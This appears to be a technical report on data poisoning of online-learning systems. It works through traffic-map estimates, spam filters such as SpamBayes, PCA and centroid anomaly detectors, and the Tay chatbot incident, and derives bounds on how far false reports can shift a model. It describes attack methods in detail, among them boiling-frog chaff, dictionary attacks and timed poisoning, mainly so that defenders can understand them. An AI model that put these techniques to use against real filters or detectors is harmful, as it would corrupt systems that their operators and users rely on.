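# Poisoning of systems that learn from user feedback and sensor reports

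## How systems learn from reports, and where an attacker can interfere

Online learning means updating a model repeatedly as new data arrive, one item or one batch at a time. Spam filters and malware scanners work this way because spam and malware keep changing after the model's release. The new data mostly come from people and machines outside the operator's control. Here, a report is any item that goes into an update, and its source is the account, sensor or device that sent it. Poisoning means sending false or deliberately selected reports to change what the system learns.

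The earliest known poisoning attack dates from 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. It targeted software that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. Two years later, researchers poisoned a spam filter with spam messages that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages.

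### The update cycle

Suppose a traffic map estimates the speed on every street from the phones that move along it. The map first shows Mill Street at 50 km/h and routes drivers down it. Phones on Mill Street then report their speeds. A filter drops every report outside the acceptance region, the range of values the operator allows into the update, say 0 to 130 km/h. The system averages the remaining reports and moves its estimate for the street towards that average. The next drivers see the new estimate, and some pick another street because of it.

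That last step creates a feedback loop, because the model's output affects the reports it learns from next, including who sends them. Suppose 50 phones report from Mill Street and 5 of them belong to an attacker. The attacker share, the fraction of reports in an update that the attacker controls, is 10%. If false reports of a jam persuade 30 of the 45 honest drivers to go elsewhere, 20 phones remain and the attacker share rises to 25%, although the attacker has added no phones. The honest drivers who stay have an emptier road and report higher speeds, which works against the false reports. The attacker share therefore depends on how many honest drivers still report, as well as on how many phones the attacker owns.

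The most obvious attack is to report false speeds, but an attacker could also send only true readings from phones on buses, which move slowly from stop to stop. The filter accepts values just inside the acceptance region whether or not they are true. Because the map is public, the attacker can check a minute later whether the last batch of reports worked.

### Three kinds of report

The map could learn from user feedback, such as a driver pressing a "traffic jam" button or rating a route. It could also learn from sensor readings, such as the speed that a phone measures. Or each phone could keep its owner's trips, train a copy of the map's model on them, and send only the resulting model change to a server, which combines the changes into one shared model. This last method is called federated learning.

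For someone defending the system, the main difference among the three is how much the operator can check. A rating expresses an opinion, and an odd opinion may be sincere. A speed has a true value, which other phones on the same street also measure. A model change is harder to judge than either, because the operator does not see the trips behind it and a single change can alter many of the model's parameters.

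Vassilev and colleagues make a related distinction between data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training examples, and model poisoning, in which an attacker with some control over the model itself sends malicious updates in federated learning. This report counts both as poisoning.

### The simplest update rule

For a single quantity, such as the speed on Mill Street, the simplest rule is

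new estimate = (1−η) × old estimate + η × report

where η (the Greek letter eta) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each report moves the estimate. With η = 0.1, an old estimate of 50 km/h and a report of 10 km/h, the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 km/h.

A high η lets the map follow real changes quickly. If an accident cuts the true speed from 50 to 10, the rule with η = 0.5 covers half the distance in one report, while η = 0.1 needs seven. But a high η also gives each new report, true or false, more weight. η also sets how fast old reports fade. After n further updates, a report's weight in the estimate is η(1−η)ⁿ, which shrinks but never quite reaches zero. For η = 0.1 and n = 20, it is about 1.2%.

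*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives the rule above as one step of gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by moving its parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is half the squared distance between the estimate and the report, a step of size η gives exactly this rule. The paper also covers a version with a penalty of strength σ on large estimates. The penalty lowers the old estimate's weight to 1−η−ησ, so the estimate is pulled towards zero.

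Larger models follow the same pattern with more parameters. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies a classifier that sorts items into two classes by a weighted sum of their features. Each arriving example changes the weights by the learning rate times the gradient of the error on that example. The paper's learning rate typically falls as more examples arrive, so later examples change the model less, which is sensible only if the patterns in the data stay the same.

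None of these formulas includes the sender's intent, so a false report of 10 km/h moves the estimate exactly as far as a true one. The next section calculates how far a series of false reports can push it.

### What is and is not poisoning

Attackers can also deceive a finished model without changing it, by giving it a crafted input. This is called evasion. Suppose the map uses a classifier to tell phones in cars from phones on bicycles, and someone crafts a bicycle's movement trace to pass for a car's. Vassilev and colleagues place evasion at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage. That division suits a model that its makers train once and then release, but a system that learns online is in both stages at the same time, so one input can both evade and poison. In the example, the trace evades the classifier, and its speed then poisons the speed estimate for the street.

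Corrupting a fixed training set once is also poisoning, but it puts the attacker in a weaker position. In this case, which Bose and colleagues call static, the attacker alters part of the data before training and cannot respond to what follows. A dynamic attacker watches the model as it learns and chooses each false item accordingly. Wang and Chaudhuri add that, unlike with a fixed training set, altering one item in a stream affects every later version of the model, and the order of the items matters, so an attacker can gain by choosing when to act. On four data sets, their attacks that exploited the order did significantly more damage than attacks that ignored it. However, their attacker knows the whole stream in advance, which no one who sends reports to a live system does, so the results are better read as a worst case than as a forecast.

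Honest error and honest drift are the hardest to tell apart from an attack. Drift is a gradual change in the model or the data, whatever its cause. A phone with a faulty receiver reports wrong speeds, which is an error, while roadworks lower the true speeds for months, which is drift. The operator wants the model to adapt to the roadworks, but this also allows a patient attacker to mislead it by imitating their effect. Vassilev and colleagues describe an industrial case in which plant operators often retrain their intrusion detectors on data from normal operation, because the signals drift as machinery ages or conditions change. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that it misses the real attack later.

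### Tay: learning or repetition?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous supposed case of poisoning by users, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as the first real-world poisoning attack and state that it updated in real time from its conversations.

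Much of the worst output came simply from Tay obeying the command "repeat after me". This was not poisoning, because repeating text on request does not update the model. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported, from a search of more than 96,000 tweets, that many of the nastiest were copies of users' own words. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced the events through threads on the message board 4chan. Users there baited Tay for hours from late morning, which the blogger judged had no lasting effect. At about 16:50 one user stumbled on the command, and five minutes later another posted instructions for using it.

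It is unclear whether users' text also changed what Tay wrote to other people. The blogger first wrote that it did, but withdrew the claim the same day after finding no instance of planted text turning up later. That search was limited because the blogger had no access to Tay's code and Microsoft was deleting tweets. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016) described a system that recorded users' text, cut it up and reassembled it in both personal replies and public tweets, though the article doubted that this should be called "learning". Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, inferred that Tay reused racist remarks with other users from a developer's boast that it got smarter the more you talked to it. But the developer spoke of "how she can speak to you", which fits a bot that adapts to each user separately. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's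 new AI chat bot* likewise reported Microsoft's promise of a personalised experience.

Tay did give some offensive replies without a command. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". That reply could have come from the day's abuse, or it could equally have been a clumsy sentence built from the public data on which Microsoft had trained the bot, as the blogger thought. Microsoft said in a statement printed by The Verge, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", but did not explain how the learning worked. It had not detailed the technology at launch either, as Fortune (2016) noted. The record therefore shows that Microsoft claimed Tay learned from conversation, and that Tay copied text on command. It is plausible but unproven that one user's abuse altered Tay's replies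 to another. Comparing Tay's answers to the same questions from an uninvolved user before and after the abuse would have settled this.

The two other real-world cases in the NIST taxonomy are less famous but fit the definition better. In one, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to shift Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. In the other, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal malware service would misclassify the family. Both systems updated themselves using the samples the attackers sent.

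### What a threat description must state

A claim that a system is secure against poisoning is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that learn from reports, the classification also needs to cover whether the attacker can react and whether the sources work together.

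The attacker's goal determines what counts as damage. An attacker who wants general damage tries to make the whole map useless, which the taxonomy classifies as an availability breakdown. One who wants Mill Street empty tries to corrupt a single estimate, which is an integrity violation by targeted poisoning. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only on inputs that contain a trigger the attacker chose, so the attacker must control later inputs as well as training data. (The taxonomy's remaining goal, extracting private information, is a different subject.) General damage tends to show up in ordinary accuracy figures, but damage to one street may not.

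Attackers also differ in when they want the model to be wrong. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish an attacker who cares only about the model at the end of the stream from one who wants it to be wrong throughout. For the second goal, they alter a run of early examples so that the system learns the wrong model, then alter others scattered along the stream to keep it from recovering.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the data, the model and its settings, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit queries and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical, while white-box analysis tests a system against the worst case. Bose and colleagues cautiously assume no limit on what the attacker knows, because attackers can infer a model's hidden parameters from its predictions alone. This risk applies to public maps, which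 publish their predictions continuously.

The attacker share has to be defined for a specific set of reports. An attacker who controls one phone in a thousand across a city may control one in three on a back street at night, and that street may be the target. The taxonomy describes attacks on a subpopulation, a group of similar cases, that need few poisoned examples relative to the size of the group. Bose and colleagues model the share as a fixed probability ε that any given item comes from the attacker. This keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out the effect on Mill Street, where the false reports themselves increased the share. A description of the attacker should also state whether they can send any value or only values inside the acceptance region, and whether they control the labels. Someone who uploads a file to a malware service usually does not decide whether the service labels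 it malicious.

Static and dynamic attackers differ in their ability to react, and some attackers fall between the two. For example, an attacker who sees the model once a day can adjust the attack once a day. The ability to react is separate from knowledge of the system, since an attacker could know every detail of it and still have to commit to all the false reports beforehand.

The taxonomy has no separate heading for coordination, which is a real gap when the data are reports. If ten pranksters each invent a speed for Mill Street, their values scatter and some of the errors cancel. But if ten phones all falsely report 12 km/h, a filter that compares sources with their neighbours may flag the honest phones as faulty. Such coordination among sources is called collusion, and a single attacker can produce it by posing as many independent sources (a Sybil attack). Collusion need not involve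 a plot. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort" for Tay's behaviour, in a statement carried in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, and Walker scoffed at the idea. The 4chan threads suggest something in between, in which strangers with no common plan all got the same instructions from one post.

A usable description for the map might be of an attacker who wants Mill Street to show less than 20 km/h between 8 and 9 on weekday mornings. They know the update rule but not η, control at most 15% of the reports from that street in any minute, and can send any speed from 0 to 130 km/h. They see the public map every minute and can coordinate reports from all their phones. An engineer can test a defence against this attacker or try to prove a limit on the damage.

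## Calculating how far an attacker can move the model

A few lines of algebra show how far false reports can push a single running estimate. In the Mill Street example, we measure each speed as its difference from the true average, so honest reports average 0. A share ν (the Greek letter nu) of the incoming reports is false. The acceptance region extends a distance r to either side of its centre, and the attacker, who wants the largest error, always sends the value at the region's edge. How far the estimate moves depends heavily on what the operator uses as the centre.

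### A fixed region and a moving one

If the operator centres the region on the true average, every false report equals r and the honest ones average 0, so the average incoming report is νr. One update then turns an estimate m, on average, into

(1−η)m + ηνr

The estimate settles where an update leaves it unchanged. Solving m = (1−η)m + ηνr gives m = νr.

An operator who does not know the true average can centre the region on the current estimate instead. The attacker can then send m + r, and the average update becomes

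(1−η)m + ην(m + r) = (1−η(1−ν))m + ηνr

which settles at νr/(1−ν). This limit is higher because any ground the attacker gains also moves the edge of the region outwards.

With η = 0.01, r = 10 km/h and ν = 0.05, the long-run shift is 0.50 km/h for the fixed region and 0.53 km/h for the moving one. The learning rate η affects only how fast the estimate approaches these limits. In both cases the estimate covers half the distance after about 70 reports, and halving η would roughly double that number. Shifts this small are hard to detect. If honest speeds have a standard deviation of 5 km/h, they alone make the estimate vary with a standard deviation of about 0.35 km/h.

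The two regions give different results once the attacker supplies every report. With a fixed region, the estimate approaches 10 but never exceeds it. With a moving region, each false report lies exactly 10 beyond the current estimate, so each update adds ηr = 0.1. The estimate is off by 10 after 100 updates and by 20 after 200, and the error keeps growing without limit.

The ν in the formula is the attacker's share of local reports. A single account may be enough to make it 1 on a back street at night, or for a product that nobody else has reviewed, even though supplying every report for a whole city seems implausible.

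### When the filter drops honest reports

The limit νr/(1−ν) holds only while the moving region still contains the honest reports. If honest speeds are spread evenly from −10 to 10, they fill the region exactly. Once the estimate has risen to 1, the region runs from −9 to 11, and the filter drops reports from the slowest honest drivers, which were pulling the estimate back the most.

For this spread of speeds, the honest reports pull the estimate back with an average force of (1−ν)m(2r−m)/(4r) per report, compared with (1−ν)m if the filter admitted them all. This pull is greatest at m = r, where it equals (1−ν)r/4. The attacker's push stays at νr, which exceeds even this maximum once ν is above 20%, and the honest reports can then no longer hold the estimate.

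The following table gives the long-run shift in km/h for r = 10.

| Attacker share ν | Fixed region | Moving region, all honest reports accepted | Moving region, honest speeds spread over ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.3 | no limit |
| 100% | 10 | no limit | no limit |

At a 15% share in the last column, the filter rejects about 23% of the honest reports. An operator who can measure that rate gets a warning before the estimate diverges.

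The attacker at the end of the previous section wants Mill Street to show less than 20 km/h and controls at most 15% of its reports. The acceptance region there was fixed at 0 to 130 km/h. If the true speed is 50 km/h, the lowest accepted report is 50 km/h below it, so the attacker can lower the estimate by at most 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 km/h, to 42.5 km/h. To get the estimate below 20 km/h, the attacker would need more than 60% of the reports. An attacker with five phones has that share only when no more than three honest drivers still report, which could happen if the false jam empties the street. The fixed region gives no protection against an attacker who is nearly alone, because it contains the false value the attacker wants.

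A narrower fixed region, such as 40 to 60 km/h, would stop this attacker completely, but it would also reject every honest report if roadworks reduced the true speed to 25 km/h. A region that moves with the estimate can follow such a change if it is gradual, but an attacker who shifts their reports gradually can move it too. If the drop is sudden, both regions reject the honest reports, because 25 km/h is outside a region of ±10 centred on 50. The system therefore needs evidence from outside the update rule to distinguish an attack from a real change in speed.

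### From one speed to many features

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, did this calculation for a simple intrusion detector. It averages its training examples to find a centre and raises an alarm for any input further than a distance r from that centre. Each input has many features, so the centre is a point in a space of many dimensions and the acceptance region is a ball. The attacker wants to move the ball until it contains a particular exploit that starts outside it.

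They proved that the attacker's best move at each step is to add a point on the edge of the ball, on the straight line from the centre towards the exploit. This is the moving-region attack on Mill Street with more dimensions. They measured the attack's progress in radii, so a shift of 1 means the centre has moved by r.

A detector that stores n examples gives each new one a weight of 1/n, so 1/n takes the place of η. If the attacker controls all the traffic, i false reports move the centre by i/n radii. When n = 100, the centre moves one radius per 100 reports, the same rate as in the back street example.

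A detector that never discards old data is harder to move, because each new example counts for less than the one before. After i false reports, the centre has shifted by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is now the number of examples at the start. To move the centre by three radii, an attacker needs 3,000 false reports against a detector that keeps only 1,000 examples at a time, but more than 19,000 against one that started with 1,000 and discards none. However, a detector that keeps everything also stops responding to legitimate changes in the data.

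Kloft and Laskov asked whether a detector with limited memory could choose better which examples to discard. The attacker made steady progress when the detector dropped the oldest example, a random one, or the equivalent of the current average. Dropping the stored example most similar to the new one seemed more promising because it keeps the memory varied. But in simulations with 100 stored examples, the attacker still advanced at a steady rate, and when the data had many features, this rule did worse than dropping the average.

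Limiting the attacker's share of traffic works much better. If the attacker controls a fraction ν of the traffic, the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1−ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. This is the limit derived above, divided by r. A single attack can move the model further by luck, but the spread around the expected shift shrinks as the detector's memory grows.

At first Kloft and Laskov assumed that the detector always accepts honest points, which they admitted was artificial. They then let it reject honest points outside the ball and added a safeguard. If the rejected fraction of honest traffic exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe earlier state and suspends learning. The bound on the expected shift becomes

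(ν + α(1−ν)) / ((1−ν)(1−α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this gives 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The safeguard prevents the runaway in the last column of the table. In the 5% row of that column, the filter rejects about 5.6% of honest reports, and the same formula gives a bound of 1.15 km/h, which is consistent with the calculated 1.1 km/h.

α is difficult to measure because an operator sees which inputs the detector rejected but does not know which of them were honest. Kloft and Laskov suggested holding incoming data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate α with confidence. In their experiment they measured it on a separate set of requests that they knew to be harmless, which not every operator has.

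A test of the theory used 2,950 real web requests and 20 classes of exploit. To get an exploit past the detector, an attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For the exploit that required the largest share, aimed at Microsoft's IIS web server, the formula predicted 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. An attacker in full control of the traffic had to overwrite at most 35% of the 250 stored examples.

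These shares are low because the exploits started just outside the ball, at 0.06 to 0.18 radii from its edge. Even a maximum shift of a tenth of a radius is enough for an attacker if harmful inputs lie that close to normal ones. The calculation therefore also needs the distance from the current model to the nearest state that would serve the attacker. That distance was 30 km/h on Mill Street and very small for some web exploits.

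The results assume that the detector starts from purely harmless data and that its radius stays fixed, as Kloft and Laskov (2012) stated in the later journal version of the paper. They noted that if the detector also learned its radius from the traffic, attackers could poison the radius. A moving centre with a radius that adapts to the spread of recent reports is a natural design for a filter, but none of the limits above apply to it.

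### The boiling frog

An attacker facing a moving region has good reason to work in small steps. Researchers named this gradual approach the "boiling frog" attack, after the tale of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied poisoning of a detector of unusual traffic in large backbone networks.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in data. Traffic on a network's links usually rises and falls together in a few such patterns, for instance between day and night. The detector treats variation along these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them.

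An attacker who plans to flood a target with traffic in a denial-of-service attack can first send useless traffic, or chaff, along the same route during the training period. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more, so PCA includes this variation among the normal patterns. When the flood comes, much of it looks like normal variation, and the detector may miss it.

In the group's initial experiments, the detector missed 4% of attacks after clean training. The miss rate doubled when chaff added an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the route, and reached 24% when it added 10%. In the boiling frog version, the attacker increased the chaff slowly over several weeks. A 5% weekly rise gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

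The method works because each retrained model treats the last round of chaff as normal, and the next round is only slightly larger than the traffic it was trained on. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that a gradual attack needs less extra traffic and takes only moderately longer. An operator who compares each week's model only with last week's will therefore see only a small change. A comparison with a model from before the attack would show the accumulated change, but it would also include any legitimate growth in traffic.

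Increasing the number of patterns PCA used did not protect it. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced it with a version less sensitive to extreme values, which resisted poisoning much better. Later sections cover such robust methods.

Some detectors based on autoencoders may be harder to poison. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, so a poor reproduction signals something unusual. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examined such detectors for industrial control systems and concluded that they were more robust to poisoning than detectors in other domains. They are not necessarily immune, however, and the industrial case in the previous section concerned the same kind of setting.

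### Choosing the moment

So far the attacker has sent the same kind of report at every opportunity. An attacker with a limited number of false reports must decide when to use them. With a constant learning rate, old reports lose influence over time, so an attacker who wants Mill Street to look jammed at 8 o'clock should send them all just before 8, but one who wants it to look jammed all morning has to start early and keep sending them.

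Wang and Chaudhuri studied this choice for online classifiers. They call the two goals described in the previous section semi-online, where only the final classifier counts, and fully-online, where every version counts. Their attacker may alter at most K examples and must keep every feature between −1 and 1, so in this report's terms the acceptance region is fixed.

The attacker uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each example affects the final classifier. This is the example's effect on the next version of the classifier, multiplied by that version's effect on the one after it, and so on to the end of the stream. For the running mean, this product is the fading weight from the previous section, η(1−η)ᵏ after k further updates. For a classifier, it also depends on the later examples, so the attacker in these experiments needs the whole stream in advance.

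Even so, there are far too many ways to pick K examples out of a stream to try them all. Wang and Chaudhuri compared three shortcuts:

- The Incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever single example currently has the greatest effect.
- The Interval attack searches for the best block of K consecutive examples.
- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack spends part of its budget at the start of the stream and the rest at regular intervals, as the previous section described.

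Each stream had only 400 examples. The four tasks were separating two artificial clusters of points, handwritten ones from sevens, sandals from boots, and spam from legitimate mail. Without an attack, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate. The Incremental and Interval attacks did the most damage to the final classifier, while Teach-and-Reinforce was generally best at keeping all versions of the classifier wrong. All three attacks were highly effective except on the artificial clusters. Flipping the labels of K examples did less damage than the best of these attacks.

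The best time to attack depended on the learning rate. When the rate was constant or fell slowly, in proportion to 1/√t after t examples, attacks on the final classifier concentrated at the end of the stream. When it fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t, they concentrated at the start and did the most damage, because early examples can then have more influence than later ones. For example, in the running mean with a rate of 0.25/t, the value used on three of the four tasks, the 10th report has about 16 times as much influence on the final estimate as the 400th.

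This seems to contradict Kloft and Laskov, for whom a learning rate that falls as data accumulate is what makes poisoning so difficult. The results differ because of who supplies the early data. Kloft and Laskov's detector begins with n clean examples, so the first false report has a weight of only about 1/n. Wang and Chaudhuri also started from a cleanly trained classifier, but they began the stream at a high learning rate, so the first few examples could undo much of that training. A falling rate therefore protects a model that has already learned from plenty of honest data, but makes a model that the operator has just launched or reset especially easy to poison.

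Wang and Chaudhuri also found the semi-online setting easier to attack than the fully-online one. They suggested, but did not test, using methods in which no single version of the classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as predicting with the average of the versions from the second half of the stream so far. Averaging would reduce the effect of a burst of false reports just before the deadline, but a steady attack would shift the average too.

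### Planning without knowing the future

In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), Zhang, Zhu and Lessard dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the data stream in advance. They treated the attack as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time while minimizing a chosen quantity.

At each step the attacker sees the current model and the next honest item, and may alter the item before the model learns from it. Each step costs the attacker

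λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (how much the attacker altered the item)

where λ sets how much the goal matters compared with keeping alterations small. The attacker wants to minimise the total over time, with later costs discounted slightly. Since the future is unknown, the attacker estimates the likely mix of future items from those seen so far, plans a number of steps ahead, carries out only the first step of the plan, and then plans afresh. Engineers use the same technique, known as model predictive control, to run chemical plants.

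In a simple test, the honest data came from two clusters centred at −1 and +1. The learner's estimates of the centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3, further from the true values. With no attack, the attacker's total loss over 500 steps was 3,643. A greedy attacker, who minimised only the loss at the current step, reduced the total only to 3,372. The attacker who planned ahead reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew the entire future.

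The planner altered the early items heavily, and once the model had moved, small alterations were enough to keep it there. The pattern was much the same on ten further tasks with real data. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven tasks where it could plan 80 steps ahead. It did less well on the other three, where computing time limited it to 20 steps. On those three, a second method, which learned an attack strategy in advance by trial and error (reinforcement learning), did better than the planner.

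Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the attacker does by not knowing the future. The loss is at most γCε/(1−γ)², where C is the highest possible cost of one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures the error in the attacker's estimate of the data. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, this is 9,900 × Cε. The total cost can never exceed 100 × C, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. An estimate from 1,000 items, the number the attacker had seen beforehand in the tests on real data, is not generally guaranteed to be that accurate. The evidence that knowing the future matters little therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

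In these tests, an attacker who saw only the past did almost as well as one who saw the whole stream. Attacks such as Wang and Chaudhuri's are often criticised for assuming the attacker sees the whole stream, but this result suggests that defenders shouldn't dismiss them for that reason. However, the attacker in these tests could alter every item in the stream, subject to a penalty, and faced no filter. Someone who can only send their own reports has far less power.

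### A sudden collapse in accuracy

The shift in a running mean grows smoothly with the attacker's share, but a classifier's accuracy can behave differently. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) analysed this with a teacher-student model, which is standard in the theory of learning. A "teacher" function supplies the correct label for each input, and a "student" function of the same form learns from the labels it receives. Before each label reaches the student, an attacker moves it a fraction a of the way from the correct value (a = 0) to the false value the attacker wants (a = 1). The model penalises larger alterations more heavily, with the penalty weighted by a parameter C, and the attack strength is 1/C.

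For a linear model that learns from very large batches, the student ends up a fraction d = 1/(C+1) of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target. This fraction varies smoothly with C, but the student's accuracy can drop suddenly. Suppose the attacker wants every classification reversed, so the target is exactly minus the teacher. The student then computes (1−2d) times the teacher's output. At d = 0.4, the outputs shrink to a fifth of their proper size but keep the right sign, so every classification is still correct. At d = 0.6, the sign is reversed and every classification is wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0% at d = 0.5, which corresponds to C = 1.

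In this example, an operator who tracks only accuracy would see nothing unusual while the attack covered almost half the distance, and would then see the model fail. Tracking the size of the model's outputs, or its confidence in them, would give an earlier warning.

With small batches the transition is less abrupt, but a given attack moves the student further. At C = 1, an attacker who plans one step ahead moves the student on average 75% of the way to the target when items arrive one at a time, 55% when they arrive in batches of ten, and 50% in very large batches. The attack weakens as batches grow because the attacker in this version applies the same a to every item in a batch. If the attacker can choose a separately for each item, the 75% holds for any batch size. Large batches are therefore a defence only against attackers who cannot tailor each report, and most people who send their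 own reports can do so.

Margiotta and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls only a fraction ρ of each batch. For large batches, this has the same effect as multiplying the penalty C by 1/ρ, so an attacker with a tenth of the labels needs ten times the attack strength to cause the collapse. But under this formula, the attacker can make up for a small share with more extreme labels. If a simple range check rejects labels beyond the attacker's target, so that a cannot exceed 1, the average label moves at most a fraction ρ of the way to the target, and so does the student. An attacker with less than half the labels then cannot reach the point of collapse in the large-batch linear model. This is the same limit as the fixed-region limit νr.

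Zhang and colleagues found greedy attacks nearly useless, while Margiotta and colleagues found that they came close to the performance of an attacker who knew the future. These findings appear to conflict because the two papers use "greedy" for different strategies. The greedy attacker in the earlier paper considered only the current step. The one in the later paper gave extra weight to the model's error at the next step and tuned that weight on simulated data. In the linear model the best weight was about 50, so this attacker was in effect planning for the long run. The later strategy also takes little computation, which makes it practical to attack long streams and larger models.

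The collapse also appeared in experiments. Margiotta and colleagues trained two small models to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and two larger image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, to tell cats from dogs. In all four, accuracy fell sharply once the attack strength passed a critical value. The learners had no defences, and the streams ran to 100,000 batches, so the results apply to an attacker who can keep poisoning the data for a long time.

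### How strong the assumptions are

All these calculations give the attacker more than most attackers have, but the advantages are not equally important.

An attacker's effect falls in proportion to their uncertainty about the current model. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker always knows where the centre is, because anyone who can observe the same traffic can compute roughly the same average. A public map publishes its estimate. Suppose that an attacker is unsure of the estimate by u, and aims that far inside the edge of a moving region to avoid rejection. Every false report then moves the estimate as if the region had a radius of r−u, and the long-run shift is ν(r−u)/(1−ν). If r is 10 km/h and u is 2 km/h, the attacker loses a fifth of the effect. Publishing the estimate less often therefore slows an attacker down but doesn't stop the attack.

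Zhang and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, who can change every item on its way to the learner. Margiotta and colleagues do the same in their main results. This assumption fits an intruder inside the data pipeline, or a company that gathers reports on the operator's behalf. A user with some fake accounts can only add reports alongside the honest ones. Kloft and Laskov's analysis is the better guide to that attacker, because it centers on the attacker's share of the data.

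All of the analyses also assume that honest data come from a fixed pattern and that honest people do not react to the model. On Mill Street, both assumptions can make the defender look safer than it is, because roadworks widen the range of changes that look plausible and drivers who avoid a false jam raise the attacker's share of the data. An engineer who uses νr/(1−ν) should therefore put in the highest local share that could arise after honest users have reacted, rather than the average share on a normal day. Bose and colleagues try to prove limits against attackers who react to the model, which a later section discusses.

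The size of the models is another reason for caution. VGG11 and ResNet18 are image classifiers from the mid-2010s, and in these experiments only their last layer kept learning during the attack. The averaging behind the formulas does not depend on a model's size, but the distance from normal to harmful behaviour may. For a large present-day model, that distance has to be measured on the model itself.

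## Protecting systems that learn from clicks, ratings and abuse reports

An operator can rarely prove that a single click, rating or abuse report is false, because each expresses an opinion. The damage from false ones depends on how the system learns from them, which differs greatly between spam filters, recommenders and the algorithms that choose headlines or adverts.

### Spam filters

A simple spam filter learns a score for every word. The open-source filter SpamBayes uses

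score = s / (s + h)

where s is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word and h is the fraction of legitimate messages that do. A word found only in legitimate mail scores 0 and one found only in spam scores 1. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the most telling words in a message, at most 150, into a score for the whole message. By default, mail up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, mail above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

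Suppose a company has trained the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the name of a supplier, Henderson, appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. An attacker sends 100 junk messages containing both the name and the common word "meeting", and the staff correctly mark them as spam. The raw score for "Henderson" rises from 0 to 0.83. The score for "meeting", which had appeared in 2,000 legitimate messages and 50 spam, rises only from 0.02 to 0.07. The attacker sent 1% of the mail but 100 of the 120 messages that mention Henderson, so the local attacker share for that word is 83%.

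False "not spam" labels lower a word's spam score. If "jackpot" appears in 500 spam messages and 5 legitimate ones, its score is 0.99. An attacker who gets 100 messages containing it labelled "not spam" lowers the score to 0.83, and 500 such labels lower it to 0.52. This attacker needs accounts whose labels the filter trusts, while the one who blocks mail from Henderson needs no account, because those messages are correctly labelled "spam" and only their choice of words is malicious.

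In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the blocking attack on SpamBayes, using a public collection of mail based on the Enron archive. SpamBayes scores each word independently, so adding words to an attack message can only help the attacker. The researchers' "dictionary attack" therefore put tens of thousands of words in each message. When they used 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups and attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

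The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the honest mail. An operator could have made the attack much harder by limiting the length of the messages used for training.

The same group's focused attack is less conspicuous. For example, a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. Tests on 20 target messages used 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

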